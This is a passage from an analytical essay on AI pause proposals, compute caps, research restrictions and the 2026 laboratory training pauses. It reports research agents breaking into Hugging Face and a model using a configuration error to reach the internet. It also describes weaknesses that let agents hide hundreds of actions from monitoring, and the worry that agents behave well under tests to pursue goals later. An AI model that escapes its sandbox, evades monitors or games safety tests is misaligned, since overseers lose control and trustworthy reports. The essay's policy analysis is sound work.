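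Advocacy for a pause could also help the other route directly. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that most campaigns against advanced AI concentrate on language models, so researchers looking for a replacement can present themselves as allies. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability", "robustness" and "adaptability". He thinks they are mostly sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince colleagues and regulators too.

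### How Byrnes changed his position

Byrnes has long believed that language models will not lead to superintelligence, but his view of a pause has changed. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he considered a proposal to pause the training of models larger than any before. He thought the pause would probably be good if language models were the route to AI that radically changes the world, but probably counterproductive if such AI would come from a sufficiently different kind of system.

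He reasoned that if the missing part was a new algorithm that needed no more compute than GPT-4, or much less, limiting the size of training runs would not delay it. He guessed that scaling was taking resources away from algorithmic work, and that limiting it would therefore make algorithms improve faster. In terms of the two-route model, he expected s to be negative. He wanted AI researchers to stop publishing ideas that could lead to such systems, though he doubted that asking them would gain much time.

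By 2026, Byrnes leaned the other way. A reader had suggested that if language models can't become superintelligent, developing them is more like improving people's own abilities than like building a superintelligence. Byrnes replied that he usually stays out of the debate about a pause because he doesn't expect it to make much difference, and that he would rather judge specific proposals. But if he had to choose, he would choose the pause side. He gave four reasons:

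1. He could be wrong about what language models can become.
2. Language models could threaten human survival even without becoming superintelligent.
3. They could also do serious harm that falls short of that.
4. A pause on them would probably push superintelligence slightly later, because language models help with coding and research and because the world keeps building more computing power.

The first is a reason to give some weight to the cases in which language models are the fastest route. The second and third are reasons to want a pause even if it doesn't change when superintelligence arrives. Only the fourth is about s, and he now expects a small delay, although he once expected a small acceleration.

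He hasn't fully explained the change. In June 2026, he added a note to the 2023 post saying he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He may now think language models are more useful for research than they were in 2023, which would fit the evidence from Cunningham and colleagues. In both years he presented his view as a guess, and nobody has measured the two effects well enough to show which is larger.

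### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, mostly because of how people would use the extra time and what would happen when the pause ended.

She expects research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, to get worse during a pause. Researchers learn by trial and error, and during a pause they could experiment only on models no more powerful than GPT-4. She compares this with the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general AI system to study. She thinks the theoretical work of that time achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas.

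Belrose also doubts that every important country would join. Countries outside a pause would have a reason to increase their efforts, and some work might move to places with looser safety rules. In the two-route model, a developer outside the pause counts as another route. If language models would reach superintelligence in 2030 and a company in a country outside the pause was two years behind, a ten-year pause everywhere else would delay superintelligence by only two years. Belrose assumes that progress in those countries would continue at a "somewhat reduced pace", so even her scenario includes some delay.

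Critics replied that she had assumed too much about alignment. They argued that training a model to behave well may only teach it to play a pleasant character, and that the failure of earlier theoretical work doesn't show that current methods will succeed. If those methods don't carry over to superintelligence, losing access to stronger models would matter less than she thinks.

Another critic said she was attacking a pause nobody wanted. He agreed that stopping temporarily and then removing every limit would be dangerous, and favoured immediate monitoring and limits on dangerous models as a first step towards an international agreement. He argued that countries can restrain a valuable technology, citing the ban on CFCs, chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. A commenter objected that the nuclear case is different, because the powerful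 countries already had large arsenals and only made it expensive for poorer ones to build their own.

Belrose replied that calling a pause a first step doesn't make the second step happen. She would also oppose a successful global pause, because she put the chance that it would lead to tyranny at 30% to 40%, compared with a 1% to 2% chance of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment. Someone with a much higher estimate of the second risk could use the same reasoning to favour a pause. A successful global pause would delay superintelligence, so this part of the disagreement is about whether the delay would be worthwhile.

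### Hardware that builds up during a pause

Belrose's other main argument is that a pause would create a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could use once the pause ended. She notes that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause on training, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could then make a sudden jump, leaving less time to find and correct problems.

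An overhang would shorten the delay without removing it. Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, so a 16-fold gain equals a little under two years of growth. If language models would otherwise have reached superintelligence ten years late, in 2040, cheaper chips might bring that forward to 2038. The gain could be larger if factories also kept adding to the stock of chips throughout the pause, or smaller if a lack of new models reduced demand for chips. No overhang could bring language models to superintelligence while the pause held.

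The danger Belrose describes comes from using all the accumulated computing power at once. Governments could raise the limit gradually, but she doubts they would manage a carefully planned exit. Even with a gradual increase, the hardware available for training would grow faster than it would have without a pause.

*We're not ready* describes a similar risk from a partial pause that bans large training runs but allows better algorithms, further training of existing models and more chip production. These advances would accumulate during the ban, so progress afterward could be much faster than if there had been no pause. The ban might also effectively end early if developers found a way to scale up that the rules didn't cover.

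Whether an overhang cancels most of the delay depends largely on the length of the pause. One forum commenter guessed that algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress, so a six-month pause would give people six more months with current models but three fewer with later, more powerful ones, for a net delay of three months. Another commenter pointed out that developers could reach human-level AI during the pause, through better algorithms and by letting models work longer on each problem, so the pause might never end in a sudden use of accumulated hardware.

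## What would a pause have to restrict to cover every route?

To cover every route to superintelligence, a pause would have to limit large training runs, further training of existing models, and research into new ways of learning. Most proposals deal with large training runs. Research is the hardest of the three to limit, because developing a new learning method may not require a data centre or a company.

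### What the proposals ask for

The best-known proposal is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. The pause would have covered any training method, including reinforcement learning, that produced a system stronger than GPT-4. But the letter included no measure of power, and developers can't be sure how powerful a system will be until they have trained it. The signatories also said they didn't want to pause AI development in general, so a researcher could have spent the six months testing a new learning algorithm on small systems.

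The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly backed the project. The ban would cover every route because it applies to the result, regardless of the system's size or the method used to build it. The statement does not specify who would detect a dangerous project or when the project would have to stop.

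A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published a draft treaty with detailed rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits both training and research. The training limits are:

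| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of post-training on an existing model | Banned |

GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computing as the draft would allow. The draft also limits post-training because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and they have released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those weights, but governments could try to stop people from improving the models much further.

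This limit would affect reinforcement learning at the scale that leading developers use. DeepSeek's post-training of V3.2 used more than a tenth as much computing as its pretraining. If the pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, Scher and colleagues' figure for the earlier V3, the post-training would have used at least three times the limit. NVIDIA's long run on a small model took 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 6 × 10²² operations at the draft's assumed speed for an H100. It would have needed approval but would probably have been legal.

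The draft also restricts research in machine learning and "other artificial intelligence paradigms" if it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence. An earlier version, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, restricted all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. Commenting on the later draft, Scher and colleagues say the treaty should keep open the possibility of restricting fields such as brain-inspired AI if they seem likely to succeed.

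*AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, recommends a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published it in July 2026. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would first declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs. After long negotiations, training would resume under "Total Research Transparency", which would require the leading companies to publish their algorithms. In Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

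Plan A would first stop both imitation learning and reinforcement learning, then let them continue slowly. It aims for most later progress to come from larger training runs rather than better algorithms. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports transparency in the hope that it could help outsiders notice a dangerous method early. But if the method needed only a few chips, publishing it would also let anyone use it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions, although the plan explains at length how governments would see what companies are doing.

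Dario Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is much looser. According to the news agency ANI, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Evaluators could observe every stage of training at those companies, but observing a training run doesn't limit it, and they couldn't see a small group working elsewhere.

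### The laboratory pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning in 2026, mainly for security reasons, but these pauses did not cover pretraining. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

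One reason to single out reinforcement learning is that, unlike pretraining, it may let a model run programs and use tools for hours, which gives the model chances to break out of its test environment.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI responded with a broader pause on "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It is unclear from this wording whether pretraining also stopped, since pretraining normally involves no tools. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* specifies that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models.

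OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

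The pauses had little visible effect on the pace of research. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September and published its 722 manuscripts five days after training resumed. The pauses show that a company can stop one stage of training for a few weeks, which is far easier than keeping it stopped for years while competitors continue.

The table compares these pauses with the proposals:

| Proposal or pause | Imitation at scale | Reinforcement learning on existing models | A different algorithm that needs little hardware |
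|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Stopped for six months or more above GPT-4's level | Stopped if the result would be stronger than GPT-4 | Free until it reached that level |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Banned if it would produce superintelligence | Banned on the same condition | Banned on the same condition, with no means of detection |
| MIRI's draft, 2025 | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Banned above 10²³ operations | Banned if officials classify the research as prohibited, but hard to detect |
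| Plan A, 2026 | Stopped, then slowed | Stopped, then slowed | Slowed at first, but published methods could spread |
| Amodei's proposal, 2026 | Slowed if companies and countries agree | Slowed if companies and countries agree | Not covered outside the participating companies |
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Continued | Partly stopped | Not covered |
| Anthropic's pause, August 2026 | Continued | Higher-risk environments stopped | Not covered |
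| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Unclear | Stopped for the most capable models | Not covered |

### Treating kinds of learning differently

Some researchers would permanently distinguish imitation from other kinds of learning. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they had that control. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

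The main objection is that accurate imitation might require a process inside the model that pursues its own goals. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in 2008. To predict a person well, a model may have to choose what to think about, with the goal of predicting accurately. Control over the world's resources would help with almost any goal, including this one, so the part of the model that makes these choices might try to gain that control.

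Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the model would have no reason to treat its choices as affecting the outside world, because in all its experience they have affected only the calculation that produces the next prediction. Its goal is met or missed once the prediction is output, so later events are irrelevant to that goal. It could represent the Earth in detail, which it needs to do to predict people, and still treat its own choices as having no effect there. That theory is simpler than one in which its choices also change the world through the computer's hardware, so the model is more likely to learn it.

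The reply is fairly convincing for a system that only predicts a person's next action. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because the original argument depends on the imitator being hard to tell from a human. The further an imitator surpasses the people it learned from, the less their behaviour helps to predict its own. The argument also doesn't cover language models that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning, or the harm that people could do with an imitator.

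If Cohen and Hutter are right, a pause could allow imitation and restrict more dangerous kinds of learning. Michael Cohen and co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed such restrictions in *Science* in 2024. They focus on long-term planning agents, which are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to best achieve a goal over a long period. A system trained to maximise its reward over several years would qualify, but a base model would not. Cohen and co-authors doubt that safety tests could reveal the danger, because a capable agent might behave well during a test to pursue its goal later. They would therefore ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

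The Science proposal targets the feature that Byrnes considers most dangerous, the search for actions that achieve a goal, whichever paradigm it comes from. But it is hard to decide which systems count. Training a model on programming tasks that take an hour doesn't reward plans that last for years, but the skills the model learns might combine into long-term planning. Someone could also put an imitator into a loop that repeatedly asks it what to do next. Regulators would have to judge such cases before anyone had built the system, and controlling resources would work only if the system took a lot of resources to build.

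### Why a compute cap can miss a new method

Governments can limit the computing power used for training because the largest language models need thousands of expensive chips that only a few factories make. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Their draft would require any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

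Sixteen H100s would be almost useless for training a large language model but might be plenty for a different method. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, the times would be:

| Training run | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 40 years |
| Largest run the draft allows | 10²⁴ | about 2 years |
| Brain-like system, from Byrnes's estimate | 2 × 10²² | about 2 weeks |

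The run in the last row would legally need approval, but it could use hardware that nobody monitors. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that once such a method is known, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could probably use it. He therefore thinks it would help only slightly if governments knew where all the giant data centres were and what code they ran.

Better algorithms for language models would create the same problem more slowly. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would have to be below one chip after three years to give the same protection. A draft treaty based on a computing limit, such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would become steadily harder to enforce unless something else slowed research.

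In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI calls them a gamble that 10²⁴ operations won't be enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty begins. One commenter on the post thought 10²⁰ might be enough, an amount 16 H100s could supply in under two hours. The commenter concluded that governments shouldn't rely on a plan that requires enforcing a limit that low.

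Supporters of computing limits have two replies. The first is that the limits can change. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that, under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could revise them in an emergency for up to 30 days without the governing council's approval. The second is that many ideas that look good in small experiments fail at larger scales, so researchers need large experiments to find the ones that work, and inspectors are more likely to notice large experiments. Both replies apply well to language models, but neither helps if a new method already works on a few chips. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty's computing limits would not withstand such a method, and they give this as one reason for restricting research.

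### Why research is hard to restrict

To ban dangerous research, officials would have to recognise it before anyone knows the result. The draft treaty restricts training methods that would greatly increase general ability or greatly reduce the computing needed, but encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. This line is hard to draw. The Transformer's inventors presented it as a better method for machine translation, so an official in 2017 could reasonably have treated it as research on a specific application. A theory of how the cortex learns might likewise begin as ordinary neuroscience. Rules broad enough to catch both would also restrict a great deal of harmless work.

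Scher and colleagues propose a permanent body to interpret the rules, answer researchers' questions and revise the categories as the field changes. They compare this with the way American officials decide which nuclear information is secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. The precedent is useful, but the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its 1979 lawsuit against a publication that planned to print the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in that building a bomb requires rare materials, while using a new learning algorithm might require only a computer.

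Byrnes worries more about enforcement than about definitions. He thinks the work that brings a new paradigm closer is mostly researchers experimenting with toy models and publishing the results online. He considers government regulation of this work so unlikely that he calls discussing it a waste of time.

The most detailed reply is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* by MIRI's Aaron Scher (2026), which lists 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, international search warrants, inspectors stationed at AI companies, and software that checks the companies' code for banned methods. Scher notes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems, so governments could track many of them. He also expects most people to obey the law, and guesses that a ban would reduce frontier AI research to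 between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

A ban on publishing or funding such research could delay a new paradigm even if it couldn't stop all private work. The strongest reason to think so is probably Byrnes's claim that progress depends on people openly sharing their results. If he is right, researchers working in secret would lose most of the help they now get from one another.

Scher acknowledges that about half the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100s, and that he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. He also expects AI systems to do more of the research in future. People can copy such systems easily and run the smaller ones at home, which would make them much harder to track than human researchers. Some of the measures aren't ready to use, and he doesn't try to settle which research governments should ban.

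His measures also work best when inspectors know whom to watch. Companies that train language models are easy to identify, but the inventor of a new paradigm may never have worked for one. Scher thinks that poorly funded researchers would make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all. Even a ban that cut the number of researchers from 20,000 to 200 might not be enough. Once those 200 had a first impressive brain-like system, they could do Byrnes's 30 person-years of remaining work in about two months. For Byrnes's route, a ban would have to prevent the discovery itself, because governments would have very little time to act afterward.
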